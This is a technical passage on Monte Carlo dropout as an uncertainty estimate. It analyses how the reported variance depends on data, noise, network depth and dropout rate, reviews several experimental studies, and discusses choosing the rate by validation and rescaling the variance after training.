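The variance formula for the one-layer network without weight decay contains neither the noise nor the amount of data, whereas a posterior variance such as σ²/n depends on both. The noise is absent because the scatter of the targets around their mean adds the same amount to the squared error whatever the weights are, so noisier targets raise the error without changing which weights minimize it.

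This part of the argument does not need a linear network either. With unlimited data, the mean of the targets at each input becomes the true average outcome, and their scatter becomes the noise variance there. Any network trained to the minimum of the squared error, with the same penalty, would then have the same best weights and the same reported variance at every noise level.

With limited data, the noise can affect the reported variance indirectly. One way is through the Bayesian weight decay, which becomes stronger as σ² increases, but this also moves the reported variance in the wrong direction. In the example with 10 targets, raising the noise standard deviation from 1 to 10 increases the added term from 50 to 5,000. The reported variance falls from 0.039 to 0.0003, while the exact posterior variance rises from 0.091 to 0.91. With 3,200 targets, the penalty is weaker and the reported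 variance falls only from 0.050 to 0.046, but the posterior variance rises from 0.0003 to 0.030.

Overfitting can have the opposite effect. If each input occurs only once, a flexible network can partly fit the noise, which often makes its weights larger. This may be why added noise raised the dropout variance in the nonlinear network that Djupskås and colleagues compared with a Gaussian process.

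Users also often stop training when the error on held-out data stops improving, which may happen sooner if the data are noisy. The weights then still depend on their initial values. In the one-layer network, stopping early after starting from zero leaves the variance too small. Starting from widely scattered weights can leave it too large, because differences between the weights add to the variance even after their sum is correct.

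Rescaling the targets can make the noise appear to matter when only the units have changed. Practitioners often divide targets by their standard deviation before training. For targets with a mean of 10 and a noise standard deviation of 10, the rescaled mean is 1, and the variance from the network with 500 units and a dropout rate of 0.2 is 0.0005 instead of 0.050. Converting back to the original units multiplies the variance by 100, which gives 0.050 again. Someone who compared the rescaled values across datasets would conclude that the network's predictions were less uncertain for the noisier dataset.

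### Fresh data in nonlinear networks

The proofs cover exact copies of a dataset for any architecture, and datasets with the same mean for the one-layer linear network. Training a nonlinear network on new examples can change the function that fits best, and the proofs don't show whether the variance will then rise or fall. That has to be measured in experiments, and their results differ.

Osband and colleagues compared dropout with the bootstrap on a simple regression task, using a network with two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units and increasing amounts of data. The bootstrap trains several networks, each on its own random resample of the data, and uses the differences between their predictions as the uncertainty. For the average of n readings, it gives a variance of about σ²/n, which shrinks with more data as a posterior's variance would. They plotted the mean prediction with bands of one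 and two standard deviations. The dropout distribution did not converge as the data increased, while the bootstrap gave much more sensible results. This shows that the failure can occur beyond the linear case, though the evidence is one small task judged by eye.

Verdoja and Kyrki also conclude from their experiments that the amount of data does not affect the dropout estimate. But they trained all their nonlinear networks on 32,000 samples, so this claim rests on the linear formula. The tests on nonlinear networks do support their findings about the dropout rate and the size of the output.

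The clearest contrary evidence comes from Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* They trained a deep convolutional network to estimate the distance of each pixel in a photograph, with dropout at a rate of 0.2 after every convolutional layer. They trained on a quarter, a half or all of the 400 training images in Make3D, a set of photographs with laser-measured distances. They used the same test images each time and computed each variance from 50 passes.

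| Training images | Typical error (root mean square) | Reported variance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.76 | 7.73 |
| 200 | 4.62 | 4.38 |
| 400 | 3.87 | 2.78 |

Quadrupling the data reduced the variance by 64%, close to the 75% that a 1/n law would give. On a second task, labelling the pixels of road scenes, the same increase reduced the variance of the logits (the scores that the network converts into class probabilities) by 31%. Kendall and Gal used the same weight decay in all their experiments, so a change in that penalty does not explain either reduction.

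These results show that the variance at a fixed rate can fall as data arrive. They are compatible with Lemma 1 because the larger training sets contained new photographs. Four copies of the same 100 images would have left the variance at 7.73 if training had reached the minimum. The 300 new images presumably helped the network learn features that gave more accurate predictions and were less sensitive to the loss of individual units.

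A falling variance can still be the wrong size, and Kendall and Gal had no reference posterior to check it against. Their tests on unrelated images also raise doubt about what the fall measures. When they applied the Make3D networks to indoor photographs from another dataset, the variance fell by 68%, from 15.0 to 4.87, as the training set quadrupled. This was slightly more than the fall on Make3D's own test images, even though none of the added training images came from the indoor dataset. Some of this reduction may be justified, because cues to distance carry over from one kind of scene to another. The variance of the road-scene networks, however, rose by 8% on indoor photographs.

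*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) measured how much predictions varied among networks with 1,024 hidden units trained on 200, 500 and 1,000 artificial examples. The variance due to the data fell roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, but the variance due to randomness in the training procedure was almost unrelated to n. Epistemic variance from limited data can therefore fall at the expected rate in a nonlinear network even if other sources of randomness in the predictions do not.

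In classification, researchers often measure epistemic uncertainty by mutual information, which is the entropy of the average class probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual passes. It is zero if all passes agree. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained networks with two hidden layers and a dropout rate of 0.5 on different amounts of data. On images of handwritten digits, the mutual information fell as the data increased. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it rose over some ranges of data size and fell over others. It was low for large networks with little data, where it should have been highest.

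The fixed dropout rate can't be the only cause of that result, because Fellaji and Pennerath found the same result with ensembles, which compare separately trained networks. The researchers also trained for the same number of passes through every training set of a given kind, so the networks with fewer examples received fewer updates and may have learned too little for their predictions to differ.

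An experiment in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by training for longer on smaller datasets. As the training set grew from 1% to 100% of CIFAR-10, the mutual information from MC dropout fell as expected. A second estimate, based on the variance of the logits across passes, did not fall consistently, and it rose when the researchers randomly swapped labels.

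That second estimate, however, depends on the mean logits as well as on disagreement between passes. De Jong and colleagues use the variance to draw random logits around their mean, convert these to probabilities, and take the entropy of the average. If two classes have equal mean logits, the result is high even when all passes agree. Swapped labels make the classes harder to separate and bring their mean logits closer together, which could raise the estimate even if the variance across masks stayed the same.

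Mutual information has a different weakness, because it can fall while the variance of the logits stays the same. In a problem with two classes, suppose the difference between the logits varies by one unit on either side of its mean. If the mean is 0, the probability of the first class ranges from 0.27 to 0.73. If more training data raise the mean to 5, the same variation moves the probability only between 0.982 and 0.998. The passes then agree more closely, so mutual information falls, although dropout disturbs the logits as much as before. A fall in mutual information is therefore weak evidence that the dropout distribution has narrowed.

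*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found that the mutual information from MC dropout was compressed into a fairly narrow range, and linked this to Osband's observation that the uncertainty need not converge unless the dropout rate is optimised too. These values might be good enough to identify the most uncertain input, but the work required scores whose absolute size was meaningful, so it used a richer approximate posterior instead.

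## Why one rate cannot be right for every input

An uncertainty estimate has a size, which is its general level, and a shape, which is how it varies from one input to the next. For a network with no input, only the size can be wrong. If a network predicts a function of x, its uncertainty can be right on average but too wide where there are data and too narrow where there are none.

A small Gaussian process shows the shape to expect. Suppose there are two readings, at x = −1 and x = 1, with a noise variance of 0.01. The prior standard deviation is 1 everywhere, and the covariance between the function's values at x and x′ is exp(−(x − x′)²/2). The posterior variance at x is

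1 − kᵀ(C + 0.01 I)⁻¹k

where k lists the covariances between x and the two readings' inputs, and C is the covariance matrix of those inputs. The standard deviation is 0.10 at each reading, 0.60 midway between them and 0.99 at x = 3. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, describe how engineers use this pattern to decide where to run their next expensive simulation.

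Now take a network with one hidden layer, dropout on its hidden units and the usual rescaling. Its reported variance is

Var[f(x)] = (p_d / (1 − p_d)) × Σ wᵢ² φ(aᵢ(x))²

where aᵢ(x) is the value of unit i before the non-linearity φ, and wᵢ is the weight from that unit to the output. The dropout rate appears only in the first factor, which is the same for every x. For given weights, a higher rate therefore multiplies the variance by the same number everywhere. If the variance were flat and a rate of 0.05 gave the correct 0.10 at the readings, the same weights would need a rate of 0.66 midway between them and 0.84 at x = 3.

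Retraining at a different rate also changes the weights, which can change the shape of the uncertainty estimates, but the user cannot directly control how. Rescaling the estimates after training changes only their size.

### Variance that follows the output

The second factor in the formula depends on how strongly the units respond to x, which may have little to do with how many data points lie nearby. Verdoja and Kyrki tested this on a small nonlinear network with one input and one output, trained at a dropout rate of 0.2 or 0.5. When the targets were noisy values around a constant, the network without a last-layer bias had the same variance at every input, and the dropout rate determined how large it was. A last-layer bias removes all the variance in this case.

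They then trained the network on varying functions without noise. Each input had one exact answer and there were 32,000 samples, so very little uncertainty should have remained anywhere. But the reported spread grew with the value of the output, as it does in the linear network, and was wider at the higher dropout rate.

A short inequality shows why the network can't avoid this. Without a bias in the last layer, the mean output of the one-hidden-layer network is Σ wᵢφ(aᵢ). The sum of the squares of K numbers is at least the square of their sum divided by K, so

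standard deviation ≥ |mean output| × √(p_d / ((1 − p_d)K))

The same minimum applies to deeper networks with dropout on a last hidden layer of K units, since random masks in earlier layers can't lower it. With 50 units and a rate of 0.2, the standard deviation is at least 7% of the mean output. That minimum is 0.07 where the network predicts 1 and 0.7 where it predicts 10, however much training data there is at either input.

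If the last layer has a bias b, the minimum depends instead on the distance between the mean output and b. Subtracting the average from the targets before training has a similar effect. The minimum is then zero for average predictions and grows towards both extremes, so unusually low and unusually high predictions both get wide bands.

The effect can be hard to recognise in applications. *Predicting the Kinematics of the Cold Circumgalactic Medium from its Morphology* (2026) used MC dropout in a network that predicts gas velocities from images, and found no significant correlation between the dropout standard deviation and the errors. The paper attributes this to large aleatoric uncertainty. It also suggests that the passes may disagree more on brighter pixels because such pixels are rarer in the training set. Stronger responses from the hidden units could also produce this disagreement,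 even if bright pixels were common.

### Why a shallow network cannot be less certain in a gap

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved a stricter limit on the shape. Their theorem covers fully connected networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, dropout on the hidden units and no dropout on the inputs. The variance of such a network is a convex function of x, so on the straight line between any two inputs it can't exceed the larger of its values at those inputs. If the standard deviation is 0.10 at both x = −1 and x = 1, it is at most 0.10 at x = 0, where the Gaussian process above has 0.60.

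The proof takes four steps:

1. Without dropout on the inputs, the first layer is the same in every pass, so each aᵢ(x) is a fixed linear function of x plus a constant.
2. The masks of different units are independent, so the variances of their contributions add up, which gives the formula above.
3. The square of a ReLU is zero for negative values and a² for positive ones. This is a convex function of a, and it remains convex when a is a linear function of x.
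4. A sum of convex functions with non-negative coefficients is convex.

This argument does not depend on the data, the loss, the weight decay or the dropout rate, so no choice of rate can produce higher uncertainty in a gap between two regions of low uncertainty. The theorem extends to any non-linearity whose square is convex, which excludes tanh because it levels off. The theorem also requires the masks to be independent, since correlated masks could add negative terms to the variance.

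Foong and colleagues confirmed the limit by training a dropout network with 50 hidden units directly on a target variance that was high in the middle. The network's closest fit was an almost constant variance, too low near the middle and too high further out.

A convex variance can be correct. Exact Bayesian linear regression has one, because a straight line that is well known at two points is also well known between them. The theorem shows a fault in dropout only if the exact posterior of the same ReLU network becomes wider in a gap. Foong and colleagues checked this with two clusters of data in two dimensions and two reference posteriors, a long sampling run and the Gaussian process that the network approaches as its width grows. The references were almost indistinguishable, and both showed much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them. The dropout network's uncertainty was as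 low between the clusters as near the data.

### What deeper networks can represent and what training finds

The limit disappears with a second hidden layer. Foong and colleagues proved that a wide enough ReLU network can then approximate any continuous mean and any continuous non-negative variance at the same time, over any closed, bounded region. This holds at every dropout rate strictly between 0 and 1.

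Their construction uses two units in the second hidden layer that receive the same positive signal s(x) and have output weights of +1 and −1. Their average contributions cancel, so they do not affect the mean prediction. Whenever the mask drops one and keeps the other, however, the output moves up or down by s(x). Without rescaling, this adds a variance of

2p_d(1 − p_d) s(x)²

The first layer can be wide enough for its own randomness to average out, and it can learn whatever signal s(x) gives the desired variance at each input. The signal must be about 3.2 times the desired standard deviation at a rate of 0.05, and about 1.4 times at 0.5. In principle, then, the weights of a deep network can make up for almost any rate. When Foong and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers directly on a target mean and variance, it matched both.

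Ordinary training does not use that freedom well. Foong and colleagues trained networks with one to ten hidden layers of 50 units on the two clusters, using a dropout rate of 0.05 and the weight decay that the Bayesian derivation requires. At 300 points along the line through the clusters, they divided the Gaussian process's standard deviation by dropout's, so a ratio of 1 would mean that the two agreed. The ratio was somewhat below 1 at the clusters but often around 10 between them. Dropout was therefore far too confident between the clusters, and adding layers did not help.

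In a repeat of the test with a prior that favoured smaller weights, dropout was less overconfident between the clusters but more underconfident at them, especially in deep networks. The ratio fell in both places, so dropout's uncertainty still had the wrong shape.

Foong and colleagues tested whether the optimiser had failed to find a good solution that exists. They started a network with two hidden layers from weights that already matched the mean and variance of a reference posterior, then moved gradually from this matching task to the usual dropout objective. The extra uncertainty in the gap vanished, which suggests that the objective itself is at least part of the cause. A plausible reason is that, at a fixed rate, no term in the objective favours a wider spread. Two units that cancel each other don't improve the fit, and weight decay penalises their weights.

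Their last experiment shows how the wrong shape can harm active learning, in which a model chooses which examples someone should label next. Foong and colleagues started with five labelled examples from a dataset about naval propulsion and repeatedly added the one with the highest predictive variance, until they had added 50. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) on test data, beside that of a model trained on randomly chosen examples. Always predicting zero would give an error of about 1.

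| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, highest variance | Gaussian process, random | Dropout, highest variance | Dropout, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, choosing examples to label by their dropout variance gave three times the error of choosing them at random. The variance stayed high around clusters that already had many labels, so the method kept choosing examples there. The choices depend only on how the examples rank by variance, so multiplying every variance by the same number would not have changed them.

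The evidence for deep networks is narrower than the proof for shallow ones. The NeurIPS 2020 meta-review of *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, which summarizes the referees' opinions, recommended accepting the paper but making more modest claims about deep models. According to the meta-review, the experiments supported the conclusions only for small, low-dimensional data, and the effect in active learning reversed with the full set of about 11,000 examples.

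### A test with a gap in the data

Djupskås and colleagues also found a nearly flat dropout variance in networks with two hidden layers, where the theorem allows other shapes. They drew inputs between −1.3 and 1.3, excluding those from −0.5 to 0.5, and generated the targets from a sine wave plus a random quadratic curve. They used training sets of 15, 50 or 150 points with a noise standard deviation of 0.05, and another of 50 points with a standard deviation of 0.2.

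The dropout network had 32 ReLU units in each hidden layer and a dropout rate of 0.15. One reference was a Gaussian process with covariance settings fitted to the data. The other was a Bayesian network with two hidden layers of tanh units and weights sampled from the posterior.

All three methods predicted the function better with more data. The two references had narrow 95% bands where there were data and wider ones in the gap and beyond the ends. The dropout band had roughly the same width everywhere, and in places it was narrower away from the data than near them.

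Raising the noise from 0.05 to 0.2 increased the dropout variance where there were data, unlike in the fully trained linear network. The variance in the gap rose by a similar amount, so the band widened but stayed flat. Djupskås and colleagues add that the dropout variance did not resemble the noise even when they included the noise level in the loss.

A two-dimensional test gave the same result. The target was a smooth surface with rapid ripples inside a circle, and all the training points lay outside it. To get fits of similar quality, the researchers trained the Gaussian process on 500 points and a dropout network with 124 units per layer on 10,000 points. The Gaussian process's uncertainty was low around the circle and high inside it. The dropout variance was constant across the surface, although the network's errors were large inside the circle.

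Random initialisation did not explain the flat band. Four networks with different random seeds gave different mean predictions, but each had the same kind of variance. Combining their predictions gave a band that widened in the gap and beyond the ends, much like those of the references. The total variance of such a combination is

(average variance within each network) + (variance of the networks' mean predictions)

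Dropout supplies only the first term, which was nearly flat. The second term added the missing variation across inputs, since networks that agree at the data can still disagree where there are no data to constrain them. A combination of networks trained without dropout came even closer to the references. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) gives a related explanation for why dropout tends to underestimate uncertainty far from the data. Dropout masks sample only networks near one trained solution, while separately trained networks can reach quite different solutions.

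This is a small study that relies largely on comparing plots. It used one dropout rate throughout, and the dropout and sampled networks had different non-linearities. A rate higher than 0.15 would probably have widened the band in the gap, but the band's flat shape gives little reason to expect that the same rate would also have been right where there was data. Djupskås and colleagues call for more experiments before anyone rejects the method.

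### When the variance does grow away from the data

Gal's experiments show that dropout uncertainty can have a more useful shape. In *Uncertainty Quality*, the fourth chapter of the thesis, Gal trained networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units on 5,000 noisy points, with a dropout rate of 0.5 after the first layer. The uncertainty increased far from the data with ReLU units, but not with tanh or sigmoid units, which level off.

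Gal found the same contrast with the carbon dioxide readings. When he extended the predictions well past the end of the record, neither network could continue the seasonal cycle. The ReLU network's uncertainty grew with distance from the record, which gave some warning of this failure. The tanh network's uncertainty stayed bounded, and Gal had to plot eight standard deviations instead of two to make the band visible.

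Gal and Ghahramani attribute the difference to the different Gaussian processes that the two non-linearities approximate, and to the fact that tanh saturates. In the variance formula for one hidden layer, each active ReLU unit's contribution grows with x² far from the origin, because the unit's output grows in proportion to x. A tanh unit's output never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the total variance of a tanh network can't exceed (p_d/(1 − p_d)) Σ wᵢ² at any distance.

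The growth in variance in ReLU networks therefore comes from the non-linearity and does not require the network to detect that data are missing. The growth can still be informative, because training favours low variance at the training inputs. With a single cluster of data, a convex variance can be lowest at the cluster and rise on every side. With two clusters, it cannot be higher in the gap between them than at both clusters, although it should be, because the gap contains no data.

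Deep networks can do better. Gal found that, on about 200 reconstructed values of solar irradiance with several stretches removed, a ReLU network with five hidden layers was more uncertain in the missing stretches than around them. However, Gal notes that a comparison with a Gaussian process showed the network considerably underestimated the uncertainty there.

It is unclear why this network had wider bands in the gaps when the one in Djupskås and colleagues' study did not. The two networks differed in depth, width, rate, weight decay and data, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

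### Where to put the dropout layers

The shape also depends on which layers use dropout. In the regression experiments on the 5,000 noisy points, Gal did not apply dropout to the input because, with a single input and a rate of 0.5, half of all masks would remove x. With those masks, the network would return the same value for every x.

Foong and colleagues turned this observation into a limit that holds at any depth. If a network with one input x drops it with probability p_d, and the standard deviations of its predictions at two values of x are both below ε, the mean predictions at those values can differ by at most 2ε√(2/p_d). For two mean predictions to differ by 1, the standard deviation at one or both values must be at least 0.25 at a rate of 0.5, but only 0.08 at a rate of 0.05. The limit becomes much weaker when several inputs change at once, because one mask would have to drop all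 of them.

Dropout on the last hidden layer creates the minimum spread that grows with the output. Verdoja and Kyrki advise limiting dropout to the inner layers when outputs vary widely, since nonlinear layers after the last mask can reduce this effect. They had seen the effect degrade uncertainty estimates in an earlier robotics project, and they cite other studies in which inner placement improved performance. They did not test this advice directly, because all their own experiments had dropout just before the final layer. The construction in Foong and colleagues' proof also gets its variance from masks on the last hidden layer, so the proof does not show that a network with dropout only in the inner layers can represent every shape.

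Using dropout only before the final layer takes less computation, because the software can compute the earlier layers once and reuse the result for every pass. Gillis and Trappenberg report that this improves on the class probabilities of an ordinary network but gives only part of the benefit of using dropout throughout the network. Because every pass uses the same internal description of the input, the variance can't reflect any doubt about whether that description is right.

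## Choosing the rate by validation, and what that measures

People usually choose the dropout rate by grid search, which means trying several rates and keeping the one that does best on data the network has not seen:

1. Set aside part of the training data, often a fifth, as a validation set.
2. Choose some candidate rates, such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5.
3. Train a separate network from scratch at each rate.
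4. Run each network many times on the validation inputs, with dropout still on at the same rate, and score the results.
5. Keep the rate with the best score, and test that network on a third set of data that played no part in the choice.

Each candidate dropout rate requires a full training run. In *Deep Learning in Wide-field Surveys*, Bom, Poh and colleagues (2019) estimated the properties of gravitational lenses from simulated telescope images, and they warn that these repeated runs may be prohibitive for large networks. They add that the aim is to set the rate where epistemic errors are reasonably defined, rather than where precision is best. A grid search, however, selects the rate with the best score, and the usual scores don't measure epistemic error separately.

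### What accuracy rewards

Accuracy, or squared error in regression, depends only on the mean of the passes. A dropout rate scores well if training with it improves the mean predictions, usually by reducing overfitting. Two networks with the same means get the same score even if the variance across passes is a hundred times larger in one than in the other.

The one-layer linear network shows a closer link between accuracy and the right variance, but one that a grid search can't exploit. In that network, dropout shrinks the prediction from ȳ to Kȳ/(K + r), where r = p_d/(1 − p_d) is the odds of dropping a unit. A little shrinkage helps on average because ȳ is noisy. If the true mean is μ, the expected squared error of a shrunken average cȳ is

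(1 − c)²μ² + c²σ²/n

This is smallest at c = 1/(1 + σ²/(nμ²)), where the odds are r = Kσ²/(nμ²), the same as at the matching rate. So the rate that is most accurate on average over many datasets would also give the right reported variance.

But a grid search uses only one dataset. With 500 units, 3,200 targets, a true mean of 10 and a noise standard deviation of 1, the matching rate is 0.0016. If ȳ is one standard error above the true mean, the most accurate rate is 0.47, because it shrinks the prediction back to exactly 10. The most accurate rate is zero if ȳ is below the true mean. Choosing correctly also lowers a squared error of about 1 by only about 0.0003, which is too small to notice in practice.

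### What log-likelihood rewards

Log-likelihood does take the variance into account. Let v be the reported variance at an input and s the noise variance that the user assumes, which is 1/τ in Gal and Ghahramani's notation. With a Gaussian prediction, the score for an outcome y is

−½ log(2π(v + s)) − (y − f̄)² / (2(v + s))

The first term penalises wide predictions, and the second penalises errors that are large for the stated width. (Gal and Ghahramani average a Gaussian density over the passes instead, which gives a prediction with the same mean and total variance.)

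Suppose v is the same at every input and the average squared error on the validation set is E. Setting the derivative with respect to v + s to zero gives v + s = E. With s fixed, the best reported variance is therefore

v = E − s

or zero if s is larger than E. The error E contains the true noise variance σ² as well as the error of the mean prediction. If s equals σ², what remains for v is the error of the mean prediction, which is what epistemic uncertainty should cover. If s is too small, a higher score requires v to cover the missing noise too, and the search raises the dropout rate to supply it.

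The next table applies this to the same linear network. The true noise variance is 1 and the posterior variance is 0.0003.

| Assumed noise variance | Best reported variance | Dropout rate that gives it | Reported / posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.2003 | 0.50 | 640 |
| 0.95 | 0.0503 | 0.20 | 160 |
| 1.00 | 0.0003 | 0.0016 | 1 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best rate rises from 0.0016 to 0.2 if the assumed noise is 5% too low, and falls to zero if it is 5% too high. Even with the noise exactly right, a rate of 0.2 lowers the expected log-likelihood by only 0.0006 per example compared with the matching rate. Distinguishing the two rates by a margin of two standard errors would take about 13,000 validation examples, four times the size of the training set.

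One response is to tune the noise as well. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, searched over pairs of precision and dropout rate on small public regression datasets, using 20% of the training data for validation. This avoids guessing s, but the Gaussian score still depends on v and s only through their sum. If v is the same at every input, a noise variance of 0.95 with a reported variance of 0.05 scores the same as 0.80 with 0.20. The score can distinguish such pairs only when v varies between inputs.

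A higher log-likelihood may also come from better mean predictions. On a dataset of building energy efficiency, Mukhoti and colleagues' grid search raised the test log-likelihood to −1.21, from −1.72 with settings from an earlier automated search. It also halved the typical error, from 1.08 to 0.54. If the total variance shrank in proportion to the squared error, halving the error would by itself add log 2, or 0.69, to the log-likelihood, which is more than the whole improvement of 0.51.

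### The grid in Gal's thesis

A grid search in Gal's thesis shows the effect of the noise term in a deep network. For the sixth chapter, *Deep Insights*, Gal and Mark van der Wilk reused the noisy data and the ReLU networks with four hidden layers from Gal's regression experiments. They tried dropout rates from zero upwards, three times each, with the precision τ set to 50, 20 or 10, equivalent to assumed noise variances of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1.

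At precision 50, networks without dropout could not capture the full range of noise in the data, and networks with higher dropout rates captured it better. The network began to underfit at a rate of 0.75, and training failed to converge at 0.9. Precision 20 gave very similar results. But at precision 10, a rate of 0.5 gave a worse test log-likelihood than no dropout.

The gap between the assumed noise and the actual errors can explain this reversal. The typical test errors that Gal plots for precision 50 lie between about 0.36 and 0.50, so the squared errors are at least 0.13. Dropout has to account for most of that when the assumed noise variance is 0.02 (precision 50), but for little of it when the variance is 0.1 (precision 10). As a check, with a typical error of 0.37 and no dropout, the formula gives a log-likelihood of −2.4 at precision 50 and −0.45 at precision 10. Both values fall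 within the ranges Gal plots.

Where the data outweigh the prior, the posterior variance is roughly proportional to the noise variance, so assuming precision 50 instead of 10 should make the epistemic variance about five times smaller. The grid search instead tends to select higher dropout rates at precision 50, which moves the variance in the opposite direction.

Gal and van der Wilk also compared the test score with the variational objective, which was highest at a rate of 0.5 for all three precisions. The score and the objective agreed well at precisions 50 and 20 but not at 10. One possible explanation Gal gives is that part of the objective depends on the rate and grows with the size of the network but not with the amount of data, so it dominates when there is little data. The score and the objective rose together at precision 10 when the training set was much larger, which supports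 this explanation.

The thesis gives two sizes for the original training set. The set-up specifies 5,000 points, but the comparison with the larger run, on 50 million points, implies 50,000. The plotted objectives show that it had about 5,000. Their value per training point is about −21,700 in the original run and about −3 in the larger one. Nearly all of the first figure is a constant that depends on the network, so its contribution per point should shrink in proportion as the dataset grows. A 1,000-fold increase would leave about −22, much further from zero than the observed −3, while a 10,000-fold increase would leave about −2.2.

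### How much the chosen rates vary

Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, documented early on how much the best dropout rate depends on the task. They tuned each method for accuracy, then measured its uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 0.1 worked best for every architecture. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, even 0.1 performed badly, so they used 0.05.

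Tuning in this way did not give consistent calibration. Osawa and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by their stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. In their ResNet-18 experiments, MC dropout raised this error on CIFAR-10 from 0.082, for an ordinary network trained with Adam, to 0.166. On ImageNet it reduced the error from 0.064 to 0.012, but only with a dropout rate that they describe as excessively tuned.

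More recent work still chooses rates by accuracy. In *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties*, Barton, Sahlén and colleagues (2026) tried combinations of dropout rate and weight decay in a network that sorts stars and galaxies by their spectra. Accuracy peaked clearly at rates between 8% and 18%, and they chose 12.5%, where it was highest. On real spectra, MC dropout raised accuracy from 91.5% to 92.6%, while calibration error stayed about the same, at 1.80% against 1.78% for the ordinary network. Barton and colleagues call the resulting uncertainties well calibrated. This is reasonable for the class probabilities, but neither accuracy nor calibration error measures whether the passes disagree by the right amount.

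Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, used MC dropout with rates from 0.2 to 0.6 in a network that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans and predicts their grade and two genetic features. The estimates of epistemic, aleatoric and predictive uncertainty all generally increased with the rate. The aleatoric estimate is meant to measure noise in the scans, yet it increased although that noise did not change. Calibration error was lowest at 0.2 or 0.25, depending on the task. For one genetic feature the best rate was 0.2, the lowest they tried, so a lower rate might have scored better. They note that their calibration scores test the output probabilities, not the uncertainty estimates.

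The best rate can also depend on how hard the questions are. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports a search over rates of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 for language models answering maths problems, with 100 examples for each pairing of model and dataset. For four of the five models, the best rate was higher on the hardest dataset than on the two easier ones. The paper suggests that harder problems may need stronger perturbations to reveal useful variation. With so few examples, some of the difference may be due to chance.

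In other cases the score barely depends on the rate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025) studies models that decide whether two records refer to the same thing. The calibration error on the validation data had no clear minimum, and only very high rates made it worse. The selected rates were above 0.5 for most datasets and above 0.8 for two. For fixed weights and a single dropout layer, going from a rate of 0.1 to 0.8 multiplies the reported variance by 36, so a flat score barely constrains the size of the variance. *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for image classifiers. Raising the rate at prediction time steadily increased the variance, while calibration and likelihood-type scores moved up and down.

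A study of software that reconstructs particle tracks, *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN* (2025), concludes that the choice of rate does not matter. It used one network trained at a rate of 10% and varied the rate only at prediction time. For a given average output, the uncertainty stayed within the same order of magnitude at rates below 30%. This is a loose standard, because with fixed weights and one dropout layer, raising the rate from 5% to 30% multiplies the variance by about eight and the standard deviation by almost three, which can still count as the same order of magnitude. The test also doesn't measure the effect of retraining at each rate.

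### Rescaling the variance after training

Instead of searching for a better rate, a user can correct the variance once training is over. The simplest method multiplies every reported variance by one factor C. Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, use the factor that maximises the Gaussian log-likelihood on validation data when there is no separate noise term:

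C = average of (yᵢ − f̄ᵢ)² / vᵢ

If squared errors are on average four times the reported variance, C is 4.

Scaling the variances by C largely cancels the effect of the rate. In a trained network with dropout only on its last hidden layer, changing the rate at prediction time multiplies every reported variance by the same number and C by the inverse of that number, so the corrected variances stay the same. Dropout in earlier layers makes this relation less exact, but Ledda and colleagues also found that the likelihood depended much less on the rate after scaling.

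They developed the correction for dropout injection, which adds dropout to a network already trained without it. Such a network was not trained with missing units, so its predictions can deteriorate quickly as the dropout rate rises. In crowd-counting tests, the researchers had to keep the rate between 0.001 and 0.01. At those rates, the unscaled variance was far smaller than the squared errors, and scaling it greatly improved the likelihood.

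The calibration was still poor. In most of the crowd-counting tests, the average gap between stated and actual coverage was more than 0.3, out of a possible 0.5. One likely reason is that C is an average of ratios, and a few points with almost no reported variance can dominate it. Suppose the squared error equals the variance at 99 points and is 901 times the variance at one other point. Then C is 10, and the corrected standard deviation is about three times too large at the 99 points. Ledda and colleagues reduced the problem by adjusting C until the over- and under-coverage balanced, which lowered the likelihood only slightly.

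They treat the corrected variance as epistemic uncertainty, but the factor matches it to the whole squared error, including the noise. For the ruler after a hundred readings, the factor would scale the reported variance to about 4.04, although the epistemic variance is 0.04.

Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, use separate factors for the two kinds of uncertainty. Their interval extends from the prediction by

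γ₁ × (aleatoric width) + γ₂ × (epistemic width)

For each candidate ratio γ₂/γ₁, Azizi and colleagues find the smallest γ₁ that covers the required share of the held-out outcomes. They then keep the ratio with the lowest quantile loss, a score that rewards narrow intervals and penalises outcomes that fall outside them. The method works with any pair of estimates, but they tested it with ensembles and resampled models, not MC dropout.

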